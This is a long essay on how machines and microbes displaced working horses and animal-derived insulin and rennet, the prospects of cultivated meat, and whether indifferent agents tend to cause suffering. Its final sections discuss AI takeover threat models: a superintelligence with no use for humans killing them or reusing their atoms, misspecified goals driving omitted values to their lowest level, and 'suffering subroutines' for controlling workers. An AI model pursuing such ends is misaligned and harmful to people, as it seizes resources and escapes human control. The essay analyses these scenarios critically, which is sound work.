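The number of horses fell largely because people bred fewer of them. Olmstead and Rhode found that breeding closely followed the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising one. A lasting 10% fall in this ratio reduced the number of colts relative to all horses by roughly 7 to 9%. By 1931, breeders were producing half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to maintain the population. The average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

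Slaughter became important later. By Csorba's figures, federally inspected plants killed about 19,000 horses and mules in 1940 and more than 357,000 in the peak year of 1952, mostly for dog and cat food. Csorba puts the share of "disappearing" animals that went to slaughter at 6% in 1940 and 49% in 1956. These percentages overstate slaughter's share of deaths, because Csorba counts only the net fall in the population as animals disappearing, and newborn colts replaced some of the animals that died. From 1940 to 1958 the plants killed about 3.4 million animals, while the population fell by 11.4 million.

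Horse numbers later recovered because people enjoy riding and keeping horses. A government survey in 1999 counted 5.3 million American horses and related animals, almost all kept for recreation. An industry estimate for 2003 was 9.2 million, but Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* notes that the surveys used different methods.

Engines ended the overworking of most horses by removing most of the reason for it, whether or not owners cared about their animals. Animal protection groups had campaigned against overworking horses for decades. New York's first such group, founded in 1866, made horses one of its most urgent concerns, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *In The City*.

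Once engines replaced working horses, most of the horse population also disappeared. We would expect this if people preserved horses for instrumental reasons, although they kept some out of affection. It is harder to say whether the decline was bad for horses. Most of it came from horses never being born, and the absence of a future cab horse is a loss of welfare only if its life would have been worth living.

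### Leontief's comparison with human workers

The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that people would become less important to production, just as horses had before tractors replaced them all. In an article from the same year, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he observed that a farmer could not put off buying a tractor by feeding the horses fewer oats. Lower wages would likewise not protect workers for long if machines kept improving.

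In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) had already used the horse to show why rising productivity need not protect workers. He imagined dividing a constant harvest by the shrinking number of horses on farms. Output per horse would rise every year, even as horses became less economical than tractors. A worker's measured productivity can likewise rise until an employer no longer needs that worker.

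The main objection is that people have powers that horses lacked. Leontief made part of this objection in 1979, writing that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote. Voters can tax the owners of machines and share out the income. People also decide what the machines are for, and they can own them. Leontief's example was an Iowa farming family that lived better and worked far fewer hours than it had fifty years earlier, because it owned the equipment that had replaced its labour.

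Conversable Economist replies that the example leaves out the neighbours, most of whom had left farming. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor had saved the labour of about 1.7 million American farm workers. Many people who left farms found other jobs, but most horses had no other work. Conversable Economist adds that, as of 2016, American unemployment had not risen steadily as Leontief feared, though inequality had.

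Property and voting rights protect people only while someone enforces them. Lowenstein is concerned with an AI powerful enough to take the resources that humans need, as are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A worker displaced by a tractor could still appeal to a government run by other people, but under such an AI there might be no government able to help.

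## Substitutes for animal products: insulin, rennet and cultivated meat

The tractor was a substitute for animal labor, and manufacturers have also found substitutes for substances that animals make. Microbes now produce most of the world's insulin and rennet, which used to come from slaughtered pigs, cattle and calves. Meat has proved much harder to replace. In 1931 Winston Churchill looked forward to growing the breast or wing by itself and escaping "the absurdity of growing a whole chicken", as Flynn recalls in *Sunday Edition* (2026), but farmers still raise whole chickens for meat.

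### Insulin

Insulin is the hormone that controls blood sugar, and people with type 1 diabetes die without it. Frederick Banting and Charles Best extracted it from dogs in 1921. From then on, nearly all insulin for patients came from slaughterhouse animals, mostly pigs and cattle, according to FDA historian Junod.

Each animal supplied very little insulin. Histories of insulin often repeat that making one pound took the pancreases of about 23,500 animals. A pound contains roughly 13 million units, so each animal gave about 550. Someone who injected 40 units a day needed 14,600 units a year, or the pancreases of about 26 animals. This is a rough estimate, because doses vary and a cow has a larger pancreas than a pig.

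The supply of pancreases fell sharply between 1970 and 1975 while the number of people with diabetes kept growing, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Genetic Literacy Project's *Human insulin saga* (2022), an opinion article, describes widespread fear of a shortage. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* calls the fear unfounded, but says it helped molecular biologists, who faced strong moral opposition to altering the DNA of living cells. The fear could have been unfounded despite the fall in supply if there had been a comfortable surplus beforehand.

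In 1982 the drug company Eli Lilly began selling human insulin made by bacteria. About 5% of patients were allergic to animal insulin. The human version rarely caused allergies, and its supply didn't depend on how much meat people ate. *Research, development, production, and safety of biosynthetic human insulin*, a later review, estimated that more than two million people were using it. By 2006 all insulin sold in the United States was synthetic, according to T1D Exchange's *Insulin yesterday, today and tomorrow*. The change took 24 years, while replacing horses on American farms took about 40.

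### Rennet

Cheesemakers use rennet to curdle milk. The traditional kind comes from the stomachs of young calves, and its main active ingredient is the enzyme chymosin. As people ate more cheese, demand outgrew the supply of animal rennet, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical encyclopedia.

Chymosin made by microbes reached the market in 1990. Producers put the calf's gene into a bacterium, yeast or mould, grow the microbe in a tank, and extract the enzyme. A safety review in the database IPCS INCHEM found that the product had the same chemical and physical properties as calf chymosin and worked in the same way. By 1999 about 60% of American hard cheese contained it, and its share of the world rennet market has since reached as much as 80%. *Danisco debuts cheese-making aid* (Merrett, 2008) reports that one manufacturer promoted its version as less exposed to price swings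 than calf rennet.

Calf rennet has not disappeared. The rules for Parmigiano Reggiano, for example, still require it.

### Why few animals were spared

Insulin was extracted from the pancreases of pigs and cattle that slaughterhouses were already killing for meat. At 26 animals per patient, two million people would have needed glands from more than 50 million animals a year. Slaughterhouses presumably still killed nearly all of those animals after bacteria replaced them as the source of insulin. The slaughterhouses lost a little income from selling glands, which may have made meat very slightly more expensive.

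The calves' stomachs used to make rennet were also a by-product, because a cow has to give birth before she produces milk and a dairy farm has little use for most male calves. Microbial rennet may even have increased the number of cows by removing a limit on how much cheese people could make, much as railways increased the demand for horses.

A substitute reduces the number of farmed animals only if it replaces something that farmers mainly keep them for, most obviously meat. Whether that would be good for animals depends partly on whether farmed animals have lives worth living.

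Insulin and chymosin were also much easier to copy than meat. Each is a single molecule, so chemists can check that the microbe's version matches the animal's, whereas meat contains muscle, fat and connective tissue. At 30 cents a unit, a kilogram of insulin would cost more than $8 million, compared with a few dollars for a kilogram of meat, so an insulin manufacturer can afford a very expensive factory.

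### How companies grow meat from cells

Cultivated meat starts with a small sample of cells from an animal. Most animal cells need a surface to cling to, so companies look for cells that can grow while floating in liquid. They also want cells that keep dividing. The cells go into a growth medium, a broth of sugars, amino acids, fats, vitamins and salts, often with added proteins that stimulate growth. A bioreactor, usually a steel tank, keeps the mixture at the right temperature and supplies oxygen. To make something like a steak, companies also need a scaffold, an edible structure on which the cells can attach and form tissue, but they can make minced products without one.

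The medium is the largest running cost, according to GFI's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026). GFI, the Good Food Institute, is a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat. Early recipes relied on serum from the blood of unborn calves or on expensive proteins, including insulin. Several companies announced in 2025 that they had reduced the cost of their medium to $0.20 a litre or less, a fall of more than 99% in a few years. What this means for the price of meat depends on how much medium the cells use:

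medium cost per kg of meat = price per litre × litres used per kg

At $0.20 a litre, medium costs $2 per kilogram of meat if the process uses 10 litres per kilogram, and $12 if it uses 60. The higher figure is already more than most chicken costs in a shop.

Contamination is another problem. Bacteria multiply much faster than animal cells, so even a few can ruin a batch. Unlike a live chicken, a tank of chicken cells has no immune system to fight them. Drug companies that grow animal cells protect them with expensive sterile rooms.

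### Humbird's estimate and the replies

In 2021 the chemical engineer David Humbird published what became the best-known estimate of the cost of cultivated meat. He modelled a large factory similar to those that make drugs from animal cells. The cells would cost about $37 a kilogram when grown in batches, and $51 in a process that continually replaces the growth medium. These figures excluded the cost of turning the cells into food and delivering it to shops. Humbird concluded that cheaper medium and more efficient cells were both necessary, but would not be enough for cultivated meat to displace conventional meat. Bigger tanks offered only limited savings, partly because it is hard to get enough oxygen to all the cells without damaging them.

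Critics replied that a food factory need not resemble a drug factory. Some evidence supports them. GFI reports that Vow, an Australian company, built a 20,000-litre bioreactor for 80% less than a similar ready-made one costs. GFI's own analysis found that food-grade amino acids cost much less than earlier reports had suggested. Two companies also say that their medium contains no proteins.

These replies weaken Humbird's assumptions about equipment and medium more than his points about sterility and tank size. In a 2023 model by researchers at the University of California, Davis, the cost was $35 a kilogram in ordinary stirred tanks and fell to $17 only in a 262,000-litre tank of a different type, thirteen times the size of Vow's.

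### Cost claims in 2025 and 2026

The Dutch company Mosa Meat grew out of the first cultivated burger, which cost €250,000 in 2013. Its recent announcement, *Securing €15M and Cracking the Cost Code*, claims a cost reduction of 99.999%. Taken literally, this implies about €2.50 a burger, or €18 a kilogram. But Green Queen's *Mosa Meat Raises $17.6M, Slashes Production Costs Ahead of Cultivated Beef Launch* reports that the company did not disclose the exact cost and that it grows only beef fat, which it mixes with plant ingredients. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what it costs to grow beef muscle.

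Friedrich (2026), the founder of GFI, argues in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* that the remaining obstacles are money and regulation. Friedrich reports that the American company Wildtype spends less than $10 a pound (about $22 a kilogram) on inputs for its salmon, and quotes an analyst who reviewed five companies' cost models and thought all five could match or beat the cost of conventional meat in commercial-scale factories. Bambridge-Sutton reports in *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?* (2026) that the consultancy Arthur D. Little puts rough parity at just under €10 a kilogram, compared with €7.60 for beef in February 2026.

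Costs have fallen a long way, but most claims about parity come from companies or their supporters and concern factories that nobody has yet run. GFI acknowledges that two company-commissioned studies left out details outsiders would need to check the results, and that no new peer-reviewed cost model appeared in 2025.

Believer Meats spent $154 million on the largest cultivated-meat factory yet attempted, a plant in North Carolina designed to make more than 10,000 tons a year. The company received permission to start production in autumn 2025 and filed for bankruptcy a few weeks later. In June 2026 the American company Upside Foods confirmed that it was interested in buying the plant (Harvey, 2026, *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats*). The largest plant in operation, Vow's in Sydney, can make at most a few hundred tons of quail a year, about as much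 meat as one large broiler shed produces.

### The market in late 2026

Companies can sell cultivated meat in Singapore, the United States and Australia. Seven companies had clearance by spring 2026, but the Good Food Institute counts only three that sold it steadily throughout 2025: Wildtype, Good Meat and Vow. Singapore has since approved a steak from the Israeli company Aleph Farms, which plans to launch it in restaurants in 2027 (Chakraborty, *Aleph Farms to launch cultivated steak in Singapore after regulatory approval*, 2026).

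Some cultivated meat products contain few animal cells. Good Meat has sold one in Singapore that was only 3% cultivated chicken, and the American company Mission Barns grows only the fat for its pork. Mixing in plant ingredients makes a product cheaper, but it also makes the product a weaker test of whether people will accept cultivated meat in place of conventional meat.

Investors have largely pulled back. Cultivated-meat companies raised $73.9 million in 2025, about half the 2024 total. Investment in all alternative proteins peaked at more than $5 billion in 2021, according to The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026). The Dutch company Meatable announced its closure in the same month as Believer (Harvey, *Mosa Meat secures new funds in testing times for cell-cultivated alternatives*, 2025). *Scale-up*, an online article, puts the median expected cost of a commercial plant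 at about $90 million, while the median European alternative-protein company has raised $4 million in total.

Several governments have banned cultivated meat before most of their citizens could try it. Italy did so in 2023, and Hungary followed. By the end of 2025, Florida, Alabama, Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska had bans, and Indiana and Texas had two-year moratoria. A federal appeals court upheld Florida's ban (Protein Report, *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge*, 2026). In June 2026, Arizona passed a milder law requiring clear labels (Giddens, *Hobbs signs 'Groseta Act'*, 2026).

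In a 2025 American survey by GFI, 59% of consumers said they were at least somewhat likely to try a free sample of cultivated meat, but only 19% said they would probably buy it. To test the effect of the label alone, researchers in Singapore served everyone ordinary chicken nuggets but told some people that the meat was cultivated. Those people liked the nuggets less unless they had also heard about the benefits of cultivated meat, so at least some of the resistance has nothing to do with taste.

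### Plants and fermentation

Plant-based food is already widely available, and worldwide sales grew by 3% in 2025 (Green Queen, *Global Sales of Plant-Based Food Grew by 3% in 2025*, 2026). That figure includes substitutes for milk and other dairy as well as meat, and it doesn't show how much animal food people gave up. They may have added plant-based products to what they already ate, just as people kept eating other meats when cheap chicken became available. Cultivated meat could also take many of its customers from plant-based meat, because surveys find that the two appeal to similar people.

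Other companies use the method behind microbial rennet to make milk and egg proteins, giving a microbe the gene for a whey or egg-white protein and growing the microbe in tanks. Each protein is a single molecule, so matching it is much easier than matching a steak. But farmers already produce whey and egg white cheaply, and a food company needs far more of either than a cheesemaker needs of chymosin. Investors still seem more hopeful about fermentation than cultivated meat. Fermentation companies raised $357 million in 2025, nearly five times as much as cultivated-meat companies, according to DigitalFoodLab's *Investments state of the ecosystem*.

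### When a substitute displaces the animal

These cases suggest four conditions that make displacement likely.

| Condition | Insulin | Rennet | Cultivated meat in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Unclear at first, but supply was more secure | Yes, or at least steadier prices | Not shown at scale |
| Equal quality | Yes, with fewer allergies | Yes | Disputed |
| No legal bar | Yes | Yes, except for some traditional cheeses | Only in a few countries |
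| No attachment to the original | Yes | Mostly | No |

A substitute can succeed without meeting all four conditions. Recombinant human insulin was better than animal insulin for some patients, so it didn't have to be cheaper. Cultivated meat doesn't yet clearly meet any of the conditions, which is one reason to be cautious about the claim that technical progress will end suffering on farms.

The first two conditions would probably matter to any agent that pursues a goal efficiently, including an AI. The other two come from human politics and taste, since a ban has to be enforced by someone and not every agent has attachments. The quality condition is also partly human, because the diners in Singapore rated real chicken lower based on what they had been told about it. An AI that used people for some task might not care whether a person or a machine did the work if the result was the same,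 so it could switch to a machine as soon as one was cheaper.

An AI would not necessarily stop keeping people once machines took over one of their uses, because it might have others for them. Farmers kept raising pigs for pork after bacteria replaced them as a source of insulin. If machines took over every use, attachment to people could still save some of them, as it has saved some horses.

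## Does indifferent use of sentient beings tend toward suffering?

Machines replaced most working horses, and microbes replaced the pigs and calves that supplied insulin and rennet. People still use billions of other animals because nothing yet does the same job more cheaply. The suffering of these animals may just reflect the particular biology of chickens and pigs, or it may be what usually happens when any agent uses any kind of sentient being without caring about it.

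### What a goal leaves out

One reason to expect harm in general comes from a mathematical result about AI. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the things the person cares about. Their model assumes the following:

- The person always prefers more of each thing to less.
- The things compete for limited resources, so more of one always uses up something that could have gone to another.
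- Each thing has a lowest possible level.
- The robot pursues its goal as far as it can.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, everything the goal leaves out is at its lowest possible level. If any omitted thing were still above that level, the robot could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on something the goal includes. That would raise the robot's score, so the world would not yet have reached its final state.

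Floor space in a broiler shed works the same way. If a farmer who cares only about the weight of chicken sold has set aside 50 of a shed's 1,000 square metres for dustbathing, filling that area with birds at the British maximum of 39 kg per square metre would add nearly two tonnes of chicken. The farmer's best plan therefore has no dustbathing area. The original model's goal omits things that matter to the person who set it, whereas the farmer's omits things that matter to the chickens, but the proof doesn't depend on whose interests are omitted.

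The lowest possible level need not be terrible, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". A second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. Roughly, each thing must bring diminishing returns on the resources it uses, and at least one omitted thing must be able to fall very far. In their example, a website's designers value advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. With all four at 5, the total value is 20. A system told to maximize only the first two would raise each to about 7.1 and let the others drop to zero, for a total of about 14.

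The theorem doesn't apply when an omitted good also serves the goal. For example, a farmer who cares only about weight will still heat the shed, because cold chicks grow badly. An indifferent agent meets a need until meeting it a little better would cost more than it returns. For the same reason, a farmer stops adding hens to a cage once the lost eggs are worth more than the space saved. The theorem also doesn't imply that an indifferent agent makes its animals as miserable as possible, since tormenting a hen takes effort and reduces egg production. The agent stops spending money to prevent her misery when the spending brings no return.

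Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the person can benefit if the robot has to leave the omitted things as they were. The person can instead keep revising the goal, which works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Lawmakers do something similar when they set a minimum cage size and later raise it. But a hen can't revise the farmer's goal, so she depends on other people to notice her condition and have the power to change it.

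### West's case for optimism

In *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, West (2017) recalls that vitamins and antibiotics had allowed farmers to keep chickens in worse conditions, and that the number of suffering animals had grown faster than the number of people. West therefore expected further progress to make things worse, until a friend's argument in 2014 changed West's mind.

1. People are generally lazy rather than evil.
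2. So the future will contain suffering only where suffering lets people be lazier.
3. The most efficient solutions to problems do not seem to involve suffering.
4. So as technology improves, people will move toward solutions without it.
5. People are also willing to make a small effort to reduce suffering.
6. Technology will make the effort required smaller.
7. So the future will contain less net suffering.
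8. So the future will be good.

West's main example is factory farming, which exists because it is the easiest way to get the food people like. If meat grown without a conscious animal became cheaper, the easiest choice would also be the kinder one. West thinks trucks similarly made it easier not to use mules, and that industrialization made it easier not to use slaves in much of the United States. In support of step 5, West observes that some people pay extra for food they believe involved less cruelty, while no large group pays extra for food that involved more cruelty.

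Readers found several gaps in West's argument. One thought "greedy" was more accurate than "lazy", since rebuilding chicken houses to give each bird less space took work. Others pointed out that total suffering could rise even if the share of beings who suffer fell, because future populations may be enormous. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, noted that a solution without consciousness also removes happiness. West's last step, the assumption that steady improvement would eventually lead to a positive total, is also doubtful, because a world can keep improving without ever becoming good.

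Steps 5 and 6 depend on people who care at least a little. An indifferent optimizer doesn't care at all, so the beings it used could rely only on step 3.

### Buhler's reply

Buhler (2023), in *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering*, accepts that step 3 fits the past but denies that it will fit the long-term future. In Buhler's view, machines replaced animals and slaves because of the physical limits of bodies, not because of suffering. Tractors would have done the job better than mules even if mules had felt nothing. The financial accounts of London's tramways support this, since the horses' largest cost was food and an unconscious horse would have eaten just as much. It was a lucky coincidence that the beings who suffered were also inefficient, but digital minds might suffer and still be efficient.

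A reader, Vasco Grilo, objected that suffering does limit production, because badly injured animals are less useful. Buhler answered, and Grilo agreed, that the limit comes from the animals' physical needs, because a farmer would have to give the same food and care to otherwise identical animals that felt nothing.

West replied with quicksort, a standard method by which computers put lists in order. It is extremely efficient and presumably involves no suffering. If someone offered a sorting method that suffered as it worked, West would expect it to be slower. West did not know whether this holds for more complex tasks, but would have been surprised if Buhler were more than 90% confident that it doesn't. (West also called quicksort provably the most efficient way to sort, which is too strong, but the point does not depend on that.)

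Buhler was sympathetic to the example and willing to extend it to other algorithms. But the example shows at most that suffering is a poor way to motivate an algorithm, and suffering could be useful for other reasons, such as experiments on sentient minds. West answered that a few such uses would not make the future bad on balance, because that would require most computation to involve suffering. Buhler, however, had claimed only that there is no reason to expect progress to reduce suffering by default.

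West had by then become less confident. In a comment that Buhler quotes, West reported being "more worried that disvalue is instrumentally useful" than in 2017, and suggested that the most efficient paperclip-making AI might feel sad when there are too few paperclips. Buhler finds this example unconvincing but welcomes the change of mind.

Buhler is right about the past cases. The replacement of mules by tractors is no evidence about whether happy digital workers would outcompete unhappy ones. But West's sorting example is still somewhat persuasive, because a designer starting from scratch would leave out a process that used resources without doing anything useful. Whether indifferent use tends toward suffering therefore depends largely on whether suffering does anything useful.

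### Pain as a control signal

Indifferent use of animals plainly tends toward suffering. New Scientist describes six children from three Pakistani families who had never felt pain because of a mutation. Because they had not learned from pain what to avoid, all had cuts and bruises, and one, who used to walk on hot coals, died after jumping off a roof.

These children lacked both the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness, but the sensation can occur without the unpleasantness. *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (Shriver, 2009) describes patients with damage to the anterior cingulate, a brain region, who said they still felt pain but no longer minded it. Rats hurt in a dark chamber normally come to prefer a light one. Rats with damage to the same region still pulled their paws away when hurt, but did not come to prefer the light chamber. So the unpleasantness seems to have a separate function,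 which is to teach the animal to stay away next time.

Even so, something other than unpleasantness might serve the same purpose. AI researchers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program gets a numerical score for what it does and learns to raise its total. Baumann suggests that negative scores might make learning more efficient, as pain seems to in animals, and that sufficiently complex learners might be capable of suffering. But the sign of the scores is partly arbitrary. Suppose a robot that never stops working gets −10 for each second in which it hits something and −1 for every other second. Adding 11 to every score changes these to 1 and 10, but the best behaviour stays the same because every plan gains the same amount. The change can matter if the task has an end, since a robot that earns positive scores can raise its total by prolonging the task. Nobody knows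 whether such a robot would feel anything, or whether the sign of its scores would affect what it felt.

Sotala and Gloor mention a similar idea from the philosopher David Pearce, who proposed minds motivated by "gradients of bliss". Such a mind would avoid a hot stove because touching it felt less wonderful than leaving it alone. An indifferent designer would have no objection to such minds, but no reason to prefer them unless they required fewer resources.

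Some fear that designers would choose pain instead, creating "suffering subroutines". These are processes or agents that a larger system creates for some task and that suffer as they carry it out. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, that builds worker robots and software agents. It might make them feel pain if that were the most efficient way to control them. It might also lack empathy, which evolved in humans for reasons that may not apply to an AI with no equals to get along with.

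The workers might also have few pleasures. Sotala and Gloor draw on a psychological theory in which negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing when afraid. Positive emotions encourage open-ended activities such as play, which build skills and friendships. A controlling AI would want the specific responses but might not want its workers to gain independent skills and allies. However, the theory concerns humans, and an engineer could probably program a robot to flee without making it afraid.

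How common such suffering would be depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) suggests that even automated stock trading might be slightly conscious. Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines* finds no sharp boundary between humans and simpler processes that take in information and act on it. If suffering instead requires a particular kind of model of oneself, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, it would be much rarer. There is even less evidence on this question than on whether insects suffer.

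Suffering can also be useful to someone who wants to study it. Robyn Crook injected octopuses with acid to find out whether they felt pain, which she could not have learned from a robot octopus. Baumann worries that an advanced AI might run many simulations of people to learn about human psychology or to predict what someone will do. If the simulations were detailed enough to be conscious, the simulated people could suffer too. An AI might find a way to make the same predictions with less computation, but not if it needed to know how something feels.

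### Happy or unhappy workers

In a 2014 book that Sotala and Gloor quote, Bostrom considers a future where most minds are software copies of human brains that work constantly. He argues that we can't be sure happy minds would be the most productive in all conditions. He asks the reader to imagine running on a steep treadmill, with the next break due in 49 years, when the runner will also die.

The economist Robin Hanson describes a similar world in *The Age of Em* (2016) but expects the copies to be generally happy, although they would spend most of their time working. Sotala and Gloor reply that even this outcome depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being.

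Small differences in productivity could decide whether an indifferent owner runs minds that suffer. Suppose a calm copy of a digital mind completes 100 tasks a day and an anxious one completes 103. An owner who cares only about output would run a billion anxious copies, or a billion calm ones if the figures were reversed. Copying makes this selection much faster than breeding, and even with breeding, small yearly gains added up to a very different broiler chicken.

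On farms, treatment that serves production can either spare animals suffering or cause it. Cows release their milk more readily when they are handled gently. But farmers limit feed for the parents of fast-growing broilers to keep them fertile, and the birds go hungry as a side effect. A digital worker might similarly suffer if whatever made it quick and careful also made it afraid.

### Animals bred to feel less

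A breeder could try to reduce animals' capacity to feel without changing the farm, which philosophers call disenhancement. Paul Thompson's *The opposite of human enhancement* (2008) discusses this as the "blind chicken problem" and finds that well-structured arguments for it conflict with a strong intuition that it is wrong.

*The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) recounts a 1985 experiment by Ali and Cheng on hens blind from hatching because of a natural mutation. Between 20 and 28 weeks of age, the blind hens laid more eggs than sighted hens on less feed. They had less damage to their feathers and combs, and did not peck or cannibalize one another. *Blind chickens lay more eggs* (Poultry World, 2007) reports that a University of Guelph researcher also found that year that blind hens started laying earlier and laid more eggs.

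Even so, no commercial breeder had taken up the idea by the time Sandøe and colleagues wrote. This is puzzling if breeders care only about money, because the early results promised higher profits as well as less pecking. Part of the reason is probably that blindness causes problems that egg counts don't capture. Blind cockerels had trouble mating, so fertility was poor. The Poultry Site's *Researcher Delves Into Why Naturally Blind Chickens Perform Better* (2007) reports that the Guelph birds needed drinking cups instead of the usual nipple drinkers, and that they adapted better with sighted birds to follow. In a later experiment on a different blind strain, nearly 30% of the chicks died, compared with 4% of sighted ones.

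The gain in welfare is doubtful too. Blind birds in the later studies walked in circles, pecked at the air and bumped into one another. They also did fewer things together as a flock, which probably matters to such social animals. Sandøe and colleagues suspect that blindness looked good in 1985 because the sighted hens pecked one another so badly. *The Effect of Lack of Visual Input on the Development of Fear* (2026) does report one possible benefit. Blind chickens stayed rigid for less time than sighted ones after a person restrained them. Researchers treat this time as a measure of fear, but the blind chickens may have recovered sooner only because they could not see the person.

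Shriver's more precise proposal, in 2009, was to remove the distress of pain and keep the sensation. Researchers had already made mice without two enzymes involved in lasting pain. The mice reacted normally to heat, but licked an injured paw much less in the hours after the injury. The licking returned when the researchers injected a drug into the anterior cingulate to make up for the missing enzymes. Another group removed a different gene, and its mice no longer learned to avoid a place where they had been hurt. Shriver thought the same might be possible in pigs and cattle.

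For a farmer, any such relief is worth adopting if:

money saved + extra that buyers will pay > cost of the change

Shriver acknowledged that some of these amounts were unknown. Animals that don't learn to avoid harm may bruise themselves more, which spoils the meat, but lower stress might improve the meat. Breeding would spread the change cheaply once someone had made it, and companies might charge more for "pain-free" meat. But the most likely buyers may not want it. In a survey mentioned in a blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, vegetarians and members of animal protection groups strongly opposed the idea of pain-free laboratory animals.

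Ordinary breeding also doesn't favor animals just because they suffer less. If a breeder selects chickens by weight, one that suffers less but weighs the same as the others has no advantage, so its genes spread no faster than theirs. Traits that reduce suffering spread when they happen to raise profits, as they presumably did when William Muir bred hens that survived better in shared cages, since hens that live longer lay more eggs.

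*Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* argues against creating such animals, but says that biotechnology companies are pursuing them and that gene editing has made them practical. The relief could be only partial. A pig that no longer minded sore joints might still be frightened or bored, and a farmer might crowd it more because it showed fewer signs of pain. Shriver therefore endorses the philosopher Bernard Rollin's rule that an engineered animal should never be worse off than its parent stock, but an indifferent optimizer would have no reason to follow that rule.

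### When use leads to suffering

A good life usually requires many things to go right, and an indifferent agent provides only those that serve its goals. Sotala and Gloor call this the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Suppose a hen has ten important needs, and each has an 80% chance of being profitable for the farmer to meet. If the chances were independent, the farmer would meet all ten only 11% of the time. This calculation exaggerates the danger, because a life can be good with one or two needs unmet, and because food, warmth and health tend to be profitable together. But the principle helps explain how a well-fed, vaccinated hen can still have a bad life.

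Suffering is likely under conditions such as these:

| Condition | Case |
|---|---|
| Meeting a need costs money, and the animal produces enough without it | A caged hen keeps laying without a nest |
| Replacing the animal costs less than caring for it | A shrimp farmer can stock extra young to make up for deaths |
| Selection for output also damages the body | Broilers grow too heavy for their legs |
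| The person who works the animal does not pay when it wears out | London cab drivers hired horses by the day |
| The suffering is itself what the user needs | Octopuses in an experiment on pain |

Other conditions lead to neutral or even good lives:

| Condition | Case |
|---|---|
| Meeting a need pays for itself | Sandy McGuckian gave his pigs fresh air and room because they were dying |
| The animal is expensive to replace | The finest carriage horses worked far shorter distances than cab horses |
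| Relief from suffering raises output | Muir's hens survived longer |
| The cheapest conditions happen to suit the animal | Beef cattle, which Bailey Norwood scored 6 out of 10, can live largely on grass |
| Something that feels nothing does the job more cheaply | Tractors ended the overworking of farm horses, along with most of the horses |

An animal can also lose its protection without anyone's attitude changing, as chickens did once vitamin D in their feed could replace sunlight.

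## Would a powerful AI keep humans because they are useful?

People keep hens in cages because they want eggs. Likewise, an AI with no concern for humans would have no reason to keep them alive, in any conditions, unless it had some use for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it would soon have no use for them.

### Why humans might stop being useful

On a page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans could survive alongside a superintelligence if they stayed useful to it or if it cared about them in particular. They rule out the first because the matter and energy in a human body could be used for something else. Better technology lets an AI make more things from the same materials, and a human worker has to compete with all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares think even fewer horses would have survived the arrival of engines if someone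 had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, easier to ride and more affectionate.

Soares (2023) similarly argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people can't yet turn a cow's atoms into something more useful than a cow. Cultivated meat is an attempt to do better, and the number of cows might collapse if it succeeds. Soares argues that an AI would likewise trade with people only until it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

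Soares also gives reasons why an indifferent AI might kill people instead of ignoring them. Living things contain energy it could use, and people who have built one superintelligence might build another that could challenge the first. Even an AI that left living things alone might enclose the sun to collect its light, which would freeze the Earth.

Some critics of the farming comparison also argue that if humans had nothing valuable to offer, an AI would gain nothing by making them miserable. Farmed animals suffer as a side effect of people getting something valuable out of them. An AI with no use for humans might kill them or leave them with very little power, but it would have no reason to crowd them, breed them for output or work them until they broke down.

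Humans could still trade with an AI that was better than them at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. As the online essay *on comparative advantage and agi* points out, the principle shows who should do which task, but the resulting wage may not be enough to live on. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce 1,000 designs or sort 100 boxes, while a person can produce one design or sort ten boxes. If the person sorts boxes for an hour, the machine saves six minutes and can produce 100 more designs, so both sides can gain. But if the AI can always add another machine for 50 cents an hour, the person's hour is worth at most 5 cents to it, or 80 cents for a sixteen-hour day.

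Grace (2023) questions another common comparison, that an AI would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. Ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning places that people can't reach, but nobody can explain the jobs to them. An AI could explain jobs to people, which removes one obstacle to trade, but people would still have to work more cheaply than machines.

### Physical work

An AI that took power before robots could run mines, power stations and chip factories would need people to run them, and in 2026 it would need a great many. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot being tested at BMW's plant in South Carolina is slower than human workers at loading parts into trolleys.

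Robots do better when the task hardly changes. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes one that cut the time for a step in making seat-belt parts from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. Another, from the Chinese company Aitu, separates pieces of a single type of fabric with 97% success, and Aitu estimates it would pay for itself in about 18 months. But Aitu's general manager said such robots could not yet run a whole production process without people. Robots have more trouble in unfamiliar homes, where those from the American company Figure completed 56% of trials of tasks such as folding towels and making beds, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

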